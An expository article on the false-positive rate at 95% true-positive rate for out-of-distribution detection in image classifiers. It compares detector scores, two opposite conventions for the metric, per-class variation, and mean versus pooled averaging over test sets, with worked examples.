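# Mean false-positive rate at a fixed true-positive rate in out-of-distribution detection, and what the average hides across test classes

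## Out-of-distribution detectors and the scores they produce

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that fall outside what a machine-learning model learned to handle. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign every picture to one class from a fixed list. A picture is in-distribution (ID) if it shows something on the list and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. The classifier has no correct answer for an OOD picture, because the list normally has no entry for "none of these". A detector is an extra rule that decides whether to accept the classifier's answer for each picture. If it rejects the answer, the system may ask for human help, switch to a safe state or abstain.

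ImageNet-1K, a standard image collection for this work, has 1,000 classes, including bagel but not donut. A classifier trained on it will often label a donut as a bagel, and the detector should flag the mistake. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, tested detectors on NINCO, a hand-checked collection of images from 64 OOD classes. The detector with the best average result still failed to flag 84% of the donut images. Under NINCO's rule, an image counts as OOD only if it contains no object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background. A photo of a donut on a plate is therefore excluded, because plate is an ImageNet class.

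### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

A detector computes one number for each input $x$, the score $s(x)$, and a higher score means that the input is more likely ID. The user picks a threshold $\tau$, and the detector accepts the input if $s(x) \ge \tau$ and rejects it otherwise. Some papers define a score that is higher for OOD inputs; multiplying it by −1 gives the convention used here. With ID as the positive class, each decision has four possible outcomes.

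| | Bagel (in-distribution) | Donut (out-of-distribution) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, $s \ge \tau$ | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Rejected, $s < \tau$ | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts, TP / (TP + FN). The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts, FP / (FP + TN). Each rate is computed from only ID or only OOD inputs, so neither depends on the ratio of ID to OOD inputs. Accuracy does depend on this ratio. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that when one class is far more common, a model can have high accuracy by always guessing that class.

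Lowering the threshold makes the detector accept more bagels and, eventually, more donuts. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this tradeoff, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. For example, if four bagels score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and two donuts score 0.7 and 0.3, a threshold of 0.8 accepts two bagels and no donuts, for a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 0%. A threshold of 0.6 accepts three bagels and one donut (TPR 75%, FPR 50%), and a threshold of 0.4 accepts all four bagels and the same donut (TPR 100%, FPR 50%).

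The area under this curve, the AUROC, equals the probability that a random ID input scores above a random OOD input, with ties counting half. In the example, the bagel scores higher in six of the eight bagel–donut pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Random scores give 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel also note that the AUROC stays the same if OOD becomes the positive class and the scores change sign. The other common summary, FPR95, uses a single point on the curve. It is the false-positive rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs.

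### Detectors that read the classifier's outputs

The detectors take their scores from different stages of the classifier. The earlier layers turn the image into a feature vector $h$ of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. The last layer computes $o = W^\top h + b$, which gives one number per class, the logit $o_c$. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities $p_c = e^{o_c} / \sum_k e^{o_k}$, which sum to 1.

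The oldest of the detectors compared here, from Hendrycks and Gimpel, takes the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

$$s = \max_c p_c$$

The case for MSP is empirical, since OOD inputs tend to get a lower top probability than ID inputs. But the top probability is a poor guide to confidence. Random noise fed to a classifier of handwritten digits received a top probability of 91% on average. The threshold can also be low. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate MSP with two ImageNet classifiers, a Vision Transformer (ViT) and an older ResNet-50, and for both, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images is a top probability of 38%. An image of a donut, which is OOD, is therefore accepted as ID if either classifier assigns "bagel" a probability of at least 38%.

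Part of the reason is that many ImageNet classes look alike. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, observed that softmax spreads the probability over the lookalikes, so a perfectly ordinary ID picture can get a low MSP only because its exact class is hard to settle. Their alternative, MaxLogit, takes the largest logit before softmax normalises it:

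$$s = \max_c o_c$$

With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, this lowered FPR95 on a set of texture photographs from 68% to 56%. On CIFAR-10, a small dataset with ten clearly distinct classes, the two scores had nearly the same average AUROC, 90.08% for MSP and 90.22% for MaxLogit.

The Energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses all the logits:

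$$s = \log \sum_c e^{o_c}$$

The general formula for Energy has a temperature parameter, set to 1 here. The three scores are closely related, since the logarithm of MSP is $\max_c o_c - \log \sum_c e^{o_c}$, which is MaxLogit minus Energy. Both terms tend to be higher for ID inputs, so the subtraction removes some of the difference between ID and OOD inputs. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 picture and a photograph of a house number have MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99 but Energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. One pair is weak evidence, but over six OOD test sets, Energy lowered the same classifier's average FPR95 from 51% to 33%.

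### Detectors that read the internal features

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, went back a layer. Their objection to softmax was that it can be confident about an input simply because the input lies far from the boundary between two classes, however strange it is otherwise. They computed the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each training class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, that records how the features spread around those means. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

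$$s = -\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes a deviation count for less in directions where the training features vary a lot. The full published method also perturbs the input slightly and combines several layers, so its results don't reflect the formula alone. With CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD, FPR95 was 67.5% under MSP, 45.5% with the formula alone, and 3.6% with the full method. Bitterwolf and colleagues apply only the formula, to the final features.

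An input that closely resembles a training class (near-OOD) is hard for this detector, as the donut suggests: a small distance to the bagel mean is enough for acceptance. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance. Write $d_c(h)$ for the squared distance to class $c$ above, and $d_0(h)$ for the same quantity computed from the mean and covariance of all training features together, without regard to class. Then

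$$s = -\min_c\,\bigl(d_c(h) - d_0(h)\bigr)$$

What remains is how much better a particular class accounts for the input than the training set as a whole does.

The nearest-neighbour detector (KNN), from Sun, Ming and colleagues' *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), measures distance to training vectors instead of class means. It scales every feature vector $h$ to length 1, $z = h / \lVert h \rVert$, and uses the negative distance to the $k$-th closest training vector as the score, $s = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the feature distribution. Bitterwolf and colleagues set $k$ to 1,000.

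ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, draws on both sources. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, start from the assumption that ID features lie mostly in a subspace with fewer dimensions than the full feature space. The residual $r(h)$ is the part of the feature vector that sticks out of that subspace. Up to a rescaling that leaves the order of the inputs unchanged, the score is

$$s = \log \sum_c e^{o_c} - \alpha \lVert r(h) \rVert$$

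that is, Energy minus a penalty for the residual. The constant $\alpha$ makes the penalty, averaged over training images, as large as the average top logit. Since ViM needs direct access to the features, Bitterwolf and colleagues count it among the feature-based methods.

### Why the two groups fail on different inputs

The last layer can destroy information. If a network has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the matrix $W^\top$ maps a larger space to a smaller one, and at least 1,048 independent directions in feature space have no effect on any logit. An input can be very unusual along those directions and still produce ordinary outputs. The residual, which is ViM's penalty term used on its own, detects such inputs but carries no information about which class they resemble. Wang and colleagues measured both effects on two classifiers trained on ImageNet, using texture photographs and iNaturalist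 plant pictures as OOD data.

| FPR95, % | BiT, textures | BiT, plants | ViT, textures | ViT, plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.65 | 64.09 | 48.55 | 19.04 |
| MaxLogit | 73.72 | 70.59 | 30.60 | 6.58 |
| Energy | 73.91 | 74.98 | 28.22 | 6.16 |
| Mahalanobis | 14.05 | 64.95 | 25.17 | 2.12 |
| Residual | 11.16 | 80.41 | 33.80 | 6.63 |
| ViM | 4.69 | 55.71 | 20.31 | 2.60 |

On BiT, a convolutional network, the residual accepts 11% of the textures where MSP accepts 77%, but on the plants it does worse than every output-based score in the table. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result on the plants to the residual's lack of class information, because the plants require fine distinctions between similar classes. ViM also gains less on the plants than on the textures, and they suggest this is because the plants have smaller residuals, on average 4.65 against 8.16. On the ViT, the contrast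 between the residual and the output-based scores nearly disappears. This may be because the network has only 768 features for its 1,000 classes, so its last layer need not discard anything. But it was also pretrained on a much larger image collection, and the comparison cannot separate the two possible causes.

Feature-based detectors can also fail on inputs that look trivial. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested detectors on plain black, white and grey images, which a broken or covered camera might produce. On ConvNeXt, another convolutional network, Mahalanobis and ViM accepted all of these images, while MSP accepted none. The classifier matters as much as the formula, since Mahalanobis on the pretrained ViT rejected them all. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) studied 44 classifiers and linked the uneven results of Mahalanobis detectors to large variations in the length of the feature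 vectors. Scaling the vectors to equal length consistently improved results. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* also reports that these detectors work well on some modern vision models and poorly on others that seem similar, and looks for the cause in the geometry of the models' feature spaces.

The donut class fits neither pattern. With the pretrained ViT, the three output-based scores accept between 79% and 81% of the donut images. ViM accepts 74%, Mahalanobis 84%, relative Mahalanobis 88% and KNN 97%. At least with this classifier, changing the source of the score does not reduce the share of accepted donut images by much.

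### Why papers want one number

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed more than 100 papers on OOD detection and closely related problems and found that they did not choose test sets consistently. Its benchmark implements 40 methods and tests each on several OOD sets, and no method performs best on all of them. Bitterwolf and colleagues combined eleven methods with 26 classifiers, which gives 18,304 false-positive rates across 64 test classes. These are too many to compare by eye, but an author who proposes a twelfth method still has to say whether it is better.

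Many papers report AUROC, a single number that covers every possible threshold, including those that would reject half of all familiar inputs. A detector in use has only one threshold. AUROC and FPR95 can rank detectors differently. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Liu and colleagues, replacing MSP with Energy improved FPR95 on textures from 59.28% to 52.79% but worsened AUROC from 88.50% to 85.22%. For someone who has already decided to accept 95% of familiar inputs, FPR95 is more directly useful because it gives the share of foreign inputs that will also be accepted.

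## Computing the false-positive rate at a fixed true-positive rate

To compute FPR95, a researcher sets the threshold from ID inputs alone and then counts how many OOD inputs get past it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the detector on ID inputs that played no part in training, and sort their scores.
2. Take the 5th percentile of these scores as the threshold $\tau_{95}$, so that 95% of the ID inputs score at or above it.
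3. Run the same detector on the OOD inputs and count those that score at or above $\tau_{95}$.
4. Divide this count by the number of OOD inputs.

Training images would be a poor choice for the first step because classifiers are usually more confident on images they were trained on. The threshold would be too high, and the detector would reject more than 5% of new ID images.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark that takes its OOD images from ImageNet's own validation set, writes the last two steps as an average of zeros and ones. For OOD images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, let $Z_i = 1$ if $s(x_i) \ge \tau_{95}$ and $Z_i = 0$ otherwise. Then

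$$\text{FPR95} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Z_i$$

FPR95 does not depend on how far a score lies from the threshold. A donut that barely passes counts as much as a donut with the highest score in the test set. For the same reason, replacing every score by its logarithm or any other increasing function of it leaves FPR95 unchanged.

### A worked example

Suppose that a detector gives 20 held-out ID images these scores:

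0.10, 0.40, 0.48, 0.55, 0.58, 0.61, 0.64, 0.67, 0.70, 0.72, 0.75, 0.78, 0.80, 0.83, 0.85, 0.88, 0.90, 0.93, 0.95, 0.97

Five donut images score 0.15, 0.30, 0.39, 0.52 and 0.66. A TPR of 95% means accepting 19 of the 20 ID images, so the threshold is 0.40, which rejects only the ID image that scores 0.10. Two of the five donut images reach the threshold, so the FPR95 is 40%.

A detector that assigns scores at random has an FPR95 of about 95%, because a threshold that accepts 95% of the positives also accepts about 95% of the negatives. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, lists this value beside its results for reference. An FPR95 of 60% is therefore much better than chance, although an AUROC of 60% is close to chance.

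FPR95 can be worse than chance even when AUROC is well above chance. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tested MSP on a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. With random Gaussian noise as the OOD data, the AUROC was 84.3% and FPR95 was 99.2%. Both results would follow if the noise images all had similar scores, above the lowest 5% of ID scores but below most of the rest. A random ID image would then usually score higher than a noise image, but nearly all the noise images would still pass the threshold.

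### Ties, interpolation and inequality signs

Software packages differ in how they compute the 5th percentile. In the example above, the threshold was the second-lowest ID score. A common percentile formula instead interpolates between neighbouring scores, and for 20 values it places the 5th percentile 95% of the way from the lowest to the second-lowest. The threshold then becomes $0.10 + 0.95 \times 0.30 = 0.385$. The same 19 ID images pass, but the donut at 0.39 now passes too, which raises FPR95 from 40% to 60%.

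The jump is this large only because the example is so small. Zhang and colleagues use 45,000 ID test images in their ImageNet benchmark, so 2,250 of them fall below the threshold, and the gap between neighbouring scores there is normally very small. With few ID images, the threshold is uncertain whichever formula is used.

Tied scores can make a TPR of exactly 95% impossible. If the two lowest ID images in the example both scored 0.40, a threshold of 0.40 would accept all 20 images and any higher threshold would accept at most 18. Several libraries use the first threshold at which TPR is at least 95%. The documentation of probly, a Python library for uncertainty estimates, states this rule, and the code of pytorch-ood (*Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*) and detectors follows it. The *metric utils* file in the code for VOS, a method of training OOD detectors, instead picks the available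 TPR closest to the target. If ties leave a choice between 94.6% and 96.2%, the VOS code would select 94.6% and the libraries would select 96.2%.

The choice between > and ≥ matters in the same situations. Liang and colleagues accept an image only if its score is strictly above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.40, that rule would reject the ID image that scores 0.40 and lower TPR to 90%, so the threshold would have to be slightly below 0.40 to give the intended 95%.

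### Why 95%

The 95% level is a convention rather than a calculated value, and researchers depart from it when they have a reason to. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) used 95% for images and 90% for text in the same paper, *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. They argued that a strict threshold allows clear comparisons among strong detectors, which supports choosing a high level but not any particular one.

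*ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of 3.1 million images with tasks that include recognising almonds, reports FPR99 alongside FPR95 for practical reasons. Every point of TPR lost means throwing away good material, and every false positive may be a contaminant or a foreign object that stays in the product. FPR95 is of little help to a user with these concerns because it assumes that 5% of good material is lost.

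The choice of true-positive rate can greatly change the FPR. In the example with 20 ID images, lowering the true-positive rate to 90% moves the threshold to 0.48 and leaves the FPR at 40%. Raising it to 99% means the detector must accept all 20 images, including the one that scores 0.10, and the FPR becomes 100%.

A user who knows the costs could derive a level. Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are ID, $c_r$ the cost of rejecting an ID input and $c_a$ the cost of accepting an OOD input. The expected cost per input is

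$$\pi\, c_r\,(1-\text{TPR}) + (1-\pi)\, c_a\,\text{FPR}$$

On a smooth ROC curve, the best threshold normally lies where the slope of the curve equals $(1-\pi)\,c_a / (\pi\, c_r)$. The TPR there would be 95% only by luck. If 100 of every 10,000 inputs are OOD, a threshold set at 95% TPR wrongly rejects 495 ID inputs to catch at most 100 OOD ones. This may be a sensible trade if accepting an OOD input causes an accident, and a bad one if it only causes a wrong caption.

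Liang and colleagues report detection error, which weights the two kinds of mistake equally: $0.5\,(1-\text{TPR}) + 0.5\,\text{FPR}$. Since they fix TPR at 95%, detection error is always 2.5% plus half of FPR95, so it ranks detectors in the same order as FPR95.

### Two opposite metrics with the same name

So far ID has been the positive class, as it is in the paper by Liang and colleagues that introduced ODIN, a detector that builds on MSP. ODIN divides the logits by a large constant before softmax and slightly alters each image to raise its top probability. The FPR is then the share of OOD images that the detector accepts. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with cropped images from a small version of ImageNet as the OOD data, ODIN lowered the FPR at 95% TPR from MSP's 34.7% to 4.3%.

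Hendrycks and colleagues instead treated OOD as the positive class when they introduced Outlier Exposure, which fine-tunes a classifier on a large collection of unrelated images to make it less confident about unfamiliar ones. Their FPR95 is therefore the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags as OOD when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. With CIFAR-10 as ID, Outlier Exposure lowered this share from 34.9% to 9.5%, averaged over several test sets.

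The two baselines are easy to confuse because both papers apply MSP to CIFAR-10 classifiers and report a false-positive rate of about 35% at a true-positive rate of 95%. In the ODIN paper, this rate is the share of OOD images accepted as in-distribution, while in the Outlier Exposure paper it is the share of CIFAR-10 images rejected as OOD.

On the 20 ID scores and five donut scores above, the second definition gives an FPR95 of 35%, compared with 40% under the first. To catch at least 95% of five donuts, the detector must catch all five, so it must reject every image that scores 0.66 or lower. Seven of the 20 ID images score that low.

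The first definition suits someone who has decided how many familiar inputs they are willing to reject, and the second suits someone who has decided how many foreign inputs they must catch. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that catching nearly all anomalies with few false alarms has high practical value. But the second threshold depends on a sample of OOD inputs, and they also stress that the kinds of outlier a system will meet may be hard to know in advance. A threshold that catches 95% of donuts may not catch 95% of fur seals. The first threshold needs only ID data, which the developer already has, and it stays the same for every OOD test set. The second changes from set to set, so an average over test sets combines results from different thresholds.

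Both definitions appear in papers from 2026. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* uses the first. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) also uses it, in nearly the same words as the ODIN paper. *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the second, defining FPR95 as the rate at which a detector misclassifies ID samples as OOD once the true-positive rate reaches 95%. This makes sense only if OOD is the positive class, because if the 95% referred to accepted ID samples, every detector would reject 5% of them. *What Information Matters?* (Wang, Qiu and Huang, 2026) uses the same definition for detectors that work on graphs.

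Readers cannot reliably tell from a paper's citations which definition it uses. *OOD-RL-Bench* uses the second definition, setting the threshold from anomalous scores and counting the clean scores above it, but the first paper it cites for the metric is the ODIN paper. *Hypergraph Neural Stochastic Diffusion* (2026) defines FPR95 in terms of "positive" and "negative" samples without specifying in the definition which samples are positive.

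The software is split in the same way. In the journal version of their OpenOOD paper, Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive and ID as negative, so the FPR@95 they describe is the share of ID images rejected. They cite the general machine-learning practice of treating the unusual case as positive. An earlier version of the paper also treated OOD as positive but described the metric as the false-positive rate "at 95% true negative rate", which the journal version changed to true-positive rate. Taken literally, the earlier wording would give 5% for every detector, because the false-positive rate is one minus the true-negative rate.

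pytorch-ood also computes the second definition. Its code labels OOD inputs 1 and ID inputs 0 and then reads off the false-positive rate, although its documentation refers users to the ODIN paper for the metric. Anyone who sets its output beside ODIN's published results is comparing rejected ID images with accepted OOD images. detectors labels ID inputs 1 and so computes the first definition. torch-uncertainty's *Source code for torch_uncertainty.metrics.classification.fpr* makes the user supply both the positive class and the level, which at least turns the choice into a conscious one.

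*Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) uses a clearer notation, FPR(S-OOD)@TPR(ID)=95, where S-OOD stands for inputs from new classes. Naming the group in each bracket removes the ambiguity. In a shortened form of this notation, the ODIN metric is FPR(OOD)@TPR(ID)=95 and the Outlier Exposure metric is FPR(ID)@TPR(OOD)=95.

### How far the two definitions can differ

The difference matters because the two numbers can be far apart. Suppose ID scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores are normally distributed with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5.

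Under the first definition, the threshold is the 5th percentile of the ID scores, −1.645. This is 1.29 OOD standard deviations below the OOD mean, so the detector accepts about 90% of OOD inputs as ID. Under the second definition, the threshold is the 95th percentile of the OOD scores, $-1 + 1.645 \times 0.5 = -0.18$. About 43% of ID inputs score lower, and the detector rejects them. The detector's FPR95 on the same data is therefore 90% or 43%, depending on the definition.

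In general, let $\Delta$ be the ID mean minus the OOD mean, $\sigma_I$ and $\sigma_O$ the two standard deviations, and $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Then

$$\text{FPR(OOD)@TPR(ID)=95} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645\,\sigma_I - \Delta}{\sigma_O}\right)$$

$$\text{FPR(ID)@TPR(OOD)=95} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645\,\sigma_O - \Delta}{\sigma_I}\right)$$

Swapping the standard deviations turns each formula into the other, so the two definitions give the same rate if $\sigma_I = \sigma_O$. Otherwise, they agree only when $\Delta = 1.645\,(\sigma_I + \sigma_O)$, in which case the two thresholds are equal and both rates are 5%.

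The choice can reverse a comparison between detectors. The following table shows three imaginary detectors that all give ID scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores with mean −1. They differ only in the spread of their OOD scores.

| OOD standard deviation | FPR(OOD)@TPR(ID)=95 | FPR(ID)@TPR(OOD)=95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 43% | 81% |
| 1 | 74% | 74% | 76% |
| 2 | 63% | 99% | 67% |

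The detector in the last row is the best of the three by the first definition and the worst by the second. AUROC agrees with the second definition in this example, but it would agree with the first if the OOD scores had a fixed spread and the ID scores varied instead.

This pattern arises because the two definitions use different points on the ROC curve. With ID as the positive class, the first reports the FPR at a TPR of 95%, near the top of the curve. The second reports one minus the TPR at the point near the left edge where the detector accepts only 5% of OOD inputs. In the first row of the table, the curve passes through an FPR of 90% at a TPR of 95%, and through an FPR of 5% at a TPR of 57%. One point does not determine the other, so converting a published FPR95 to the other definition requires the scores or the full curve.

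Real scores may not be normally distributed, but unequal spreads are plausible. The CIFAR-100 result with Gaussian noise looks like an extreme version of the case in the first row.

### The average inside the 95%

Even when the definition is clear, the 95% is itself an average over ID classes. If class $c$ makes up a share $p_c$ of the ID inputs and the detector accepts a share $\text{TPR}_c$ of them, then

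$$\text{TPR} = \sum_c p_c\, \text{TPR}_c$$

A single threshold fixes only this sum. It may accept every bagel and reject a quarter of the plates.

In *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) measured how much the TPR varied across ID classes in seven classifiers. They set one threshold for an overall TPR of 95% and then computed the TPR of each class. The table gives the MaxLogit results for five of the classifiers.

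| ID dataset | Classes | Lowest TPR, % | Highest TPR, % | Standard deviation, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 10 | 91.0 | 96.7 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 91.2 | 97.5 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 83.8 | 100.0 | 3.0 |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 75.9 | 100.0 | 5.5 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 72.9 | 100.0 | 4.8 |

This happens because typical scores differ between classes. With MaxLogit, some classes have higher top logits than others even on ordinary pictures, so a common threshold rejects a larger share of images from the classes with low logits.

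Chance explains part of the spread. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so even if every class had a true TPR of 95%, the measured values would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The observed 3.0 is only moderately larger. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, which should give about 0.7 points, so most of the observed 1.9 must come from real differences between classes. The lowest measured value among 1,000 ImageNet classes is also bound to be lower than the lowest among ten.

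Other detectors were much more uneven on the traffic signs. A nearest-neighbour detector accepted only 32.5% of the images in its worst class, and a one-class support vector machine, which tries to draw a boundary around the ID data, accepted only 0.8%. The support vector machine thus rejected almost all images of one type of sign as out-of-distribution, even though its overall TPR was 95%.

The overall TPR depends on the shares $p_c$, so it changes when the mix of classes changes. If every input to the traffic-sign system came from MaxLogit's worst class, the TPR would be 76%. Guarrera and colleagues simulated random changes in the mix for CIFAR-10 and found much smaller shifts, of around one percentage point. They argue that even this can matter because most inputs are normally ID, so a small rise in the rejection rate can produce many extra alarms.

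Their remedy is a separate threshold for each class that the classifier can predict. An image that the classifier labels "bagel" then has to score above the 5th percentile of the bagel scores. With MaxLogit, this raised the lowest TPR on the traffic signs from 75.9% to 93.3%, and on ImageNet from 72.9% to 90.0%. If bagel scores are generally high, the bagel threshold would be higher too, which could help reject donuts that the classifier mistakes for bagels. If bagel scores are generally low, the detector would accept more of those donuts.

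The effect on FPR95 was mixed. Averaged over the OOD test sets, MaxLogit's rate rose from 39% to 42% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 73% to 71% on CIFAR-100. Guarrera and colleagues describe the increase on CIFAR-10 as slight and well worth accepting, but on ImageNet the rate rose from 57% to 65%. They also acknowledge that a class with very few images has too little data for a meaningful threshold of its own.

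## Averaging the rate over test classes and datasets

A detector can reject most photographs of textures and still accept most donuts, so researchers usually measure FPR95 on several kinds of OOD input and average the results. For $K$ kinds with rates $\text{FPR}_1, \dots, \text{FPR}_K$, the mean FPR is

$$\text{mean FPR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{FPR}_k$$

A mean over $K$ test classes or datasets gives each one weight $1/K$, however many images it contains. Bitterwolf and colleagues average over the 64 classes of NINCO, so the donut class has weight $1/64$. Most papers average over whole datasets instead. *OpenOOD* (2022), which describes the first version of the OpenOOD benchmark, says it is common practice to use one dataset as ID and several others that share no categories with it as OOD.

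Some papers average more than once. Zhang and colleagues divide their OOD datasets into near-OOD and far-OOD groups, and many later papers report one average per group. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) then averages again over three ID datasets. Its method trains a classifier to rank all its classes in a fixed order for each predicted class, and flags an image as suspect if its logits break that order.

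| ID dataset | Near-OOD sets | Near-OOD FPR95, % | Far-OOD sets | Far-OOD FPR95, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 31.72 | 4 | 20.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 52.59 | 4 | 47.44 |
| ImageNet-200 | 2 | 50.05 | 3 | 27.73 |
| Average | | 44.79 | | 32.04 |

ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, has only three far-OOD sets, so each has a weight of 1/9 in the final 32.04%, compared with 1/12 for each CIFAR-10 far-OOD set. The bottom row also combines classifiers trained on different data, and every figure above it is already an average over three training runs. The 44.79% therefore summarises how well a training method tends to work, and a single classifier would have that error rate on a stream of inputs only by coincidence.

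The rest of this section mostly covers the simpler case of one classifier and several OOD test sets. Even in this case, the meaning of the average depends on which class is positive.

### With ID as positive, the mean describes one detector

When ID is the positive class, every test class faces the same threshold $\tau_{95}$. Let $P_k$ be the distribution of inputs in class $k$. The rate for that class is the probability that one of its inputs passes, $\text{FPR}_k = P_k(s(x) \ge \tau_{95})$, and the mean is

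$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_k\bigl(s(x) \ge \tau_{95}\bigr) = P_{\text{mix}}\bigl(s(x) \ge \tau_{95}\bigr), \qquad P_{\text{mix}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_k$$

$P_{\text{mix}}$ is the distribution we get by choosing one of the $K$ classes uniformly at random and then drawing an input from that class. The mean FPR is thus the false-positive rate of one detector with one threshold on out-of-distribution inputs in which every class is equally common.

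The pooled FPR puts all OOD images together and computes the rate once. If class $k$ has $n_k$ images and the total is $N$, then

$$\text{pooled FPR} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\text{FPR}_k$$

Suppose a test set has 200 donut images, of which the detector accepts 80%, and 50 mushroom images, of which it accepts 10%. The mean FPR over the two classes is 45%. The pooled FPR is 165 accepted images out of 250, or 66%. The detector and its threshold are the same for both figures, which differ only in how they weight the two classes.

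How far apart the two figures are depends on whether the large classes are also the hard ones. With $\bar n$ as the average class size, and the covariance taken across classes,

$$\text{pooled FPR} - \text{mean FPR} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(n_k, \text{FPR}_k)}{\bar n}$$

If class size is unrelated to difficulty, the covariance is zero and the two figures agree. In the donut example, the covariance is 2,625 and the average size is 125, so the difference is 2,625/125 = 21 points. The gap is often small when a collection has many classes of moderately different sizes. For example, if the standard deviation of the sizes is half their average, the per-class rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the correlation between size and rate is 0.1, pooling raises the result by only 1.25 points.

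NINCO has 5,879 images, or about 92 per class. According to the dataset note in PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.ninco*, metrics computed over the entire dataset will differ slightly from those in the original paper, because the paper takes the mean over classes. Reweighting the classes could plausibly make only a slight difference, but the metric code in pytorch-ood also makes OOD the positive class, so running it on the whole of NINCO also changes the threshold and the meaning of the rate.

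Whole datasets can differ much more in size than classes do. The near-OOD group that Zhang and colleagues use for ImageNet contains NINCO and SSB-hard, a set of 49,000 images from 980 categories. A mean over the two datasets gives one NINCO image about 8 times the weight of one SSB-hard image, and an average NINCO class about 15 times the weight of an average SSB-hard category. The supplement to *RankOOD* reports the method's FPR95 with ImageNet-200 as ID as 60.68% on SSB-hard and 39.43% on NINCO. Their mean is the 50.05% in the table above. Pooling the images would raise it to 58.4%, close to the SSB-hard result, because nearly nine in ten images come from SSB-hard.

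This calculation assumes that ID is the positive class, as in Denipitiyage and colleagues' definition of FPR95. However, their experiments use the OpenOOD software, and their tables mark some baselines as missing because OpenOOD does not report them, which suggests that the baseline figures come from OpenOOD. If the figures follow OpenOOD's convention, OOD is the positive class and the two rates are shares of ID images rejected. The pooled rate could then be anywhere between 39.43% and 60.68%, and computing it would require the scores.

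The class mean is also unattractive when the classes are very narrow. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* has 655 images of 522 different things, so at least 389 of its classes have only one image, and the rate for each of those classes can only be 0% or 100%. The benchmark instead computes one rate over all its images. Because the threshold is fixed by ID data, a larger sample of the same kind of image makes that rate more precise without changing its expected value.

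### With OOD as positive, every test set gets its own threshold

When OOD is the positive class, each class $k$ has its own threshold $\tau_k$, which catches 95% of that class. The mean becomes

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_{\text{ID}}\bigl(s(x) < \tau_k\bigr)$$

The ID data are now the same in every term and the threshold varies. A deployed system can use $K$ thresholds only if it has some other source of information about which kind of OOD input to expect, and with that information it would hardly need the detector.

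An example with two OOD test sets, one easy and one hard, with equal numbers of images, shows the consequences. Suppose the scores in each group are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 for ID images, −4 for the easy OOD set and −1 for the hard one.

| | ID as positive | OOD as positive |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the easy set | −1.645 | −2.355 |
| Threshold for the hard set | −1.645 | 0.645 |
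| FPR95, easy set | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| FPR95, hard set | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| Mean FPR | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Threshold for the pooled set | −1.645 | 0.282 |
| Pooled FPR | 37.5% | 61.1% |

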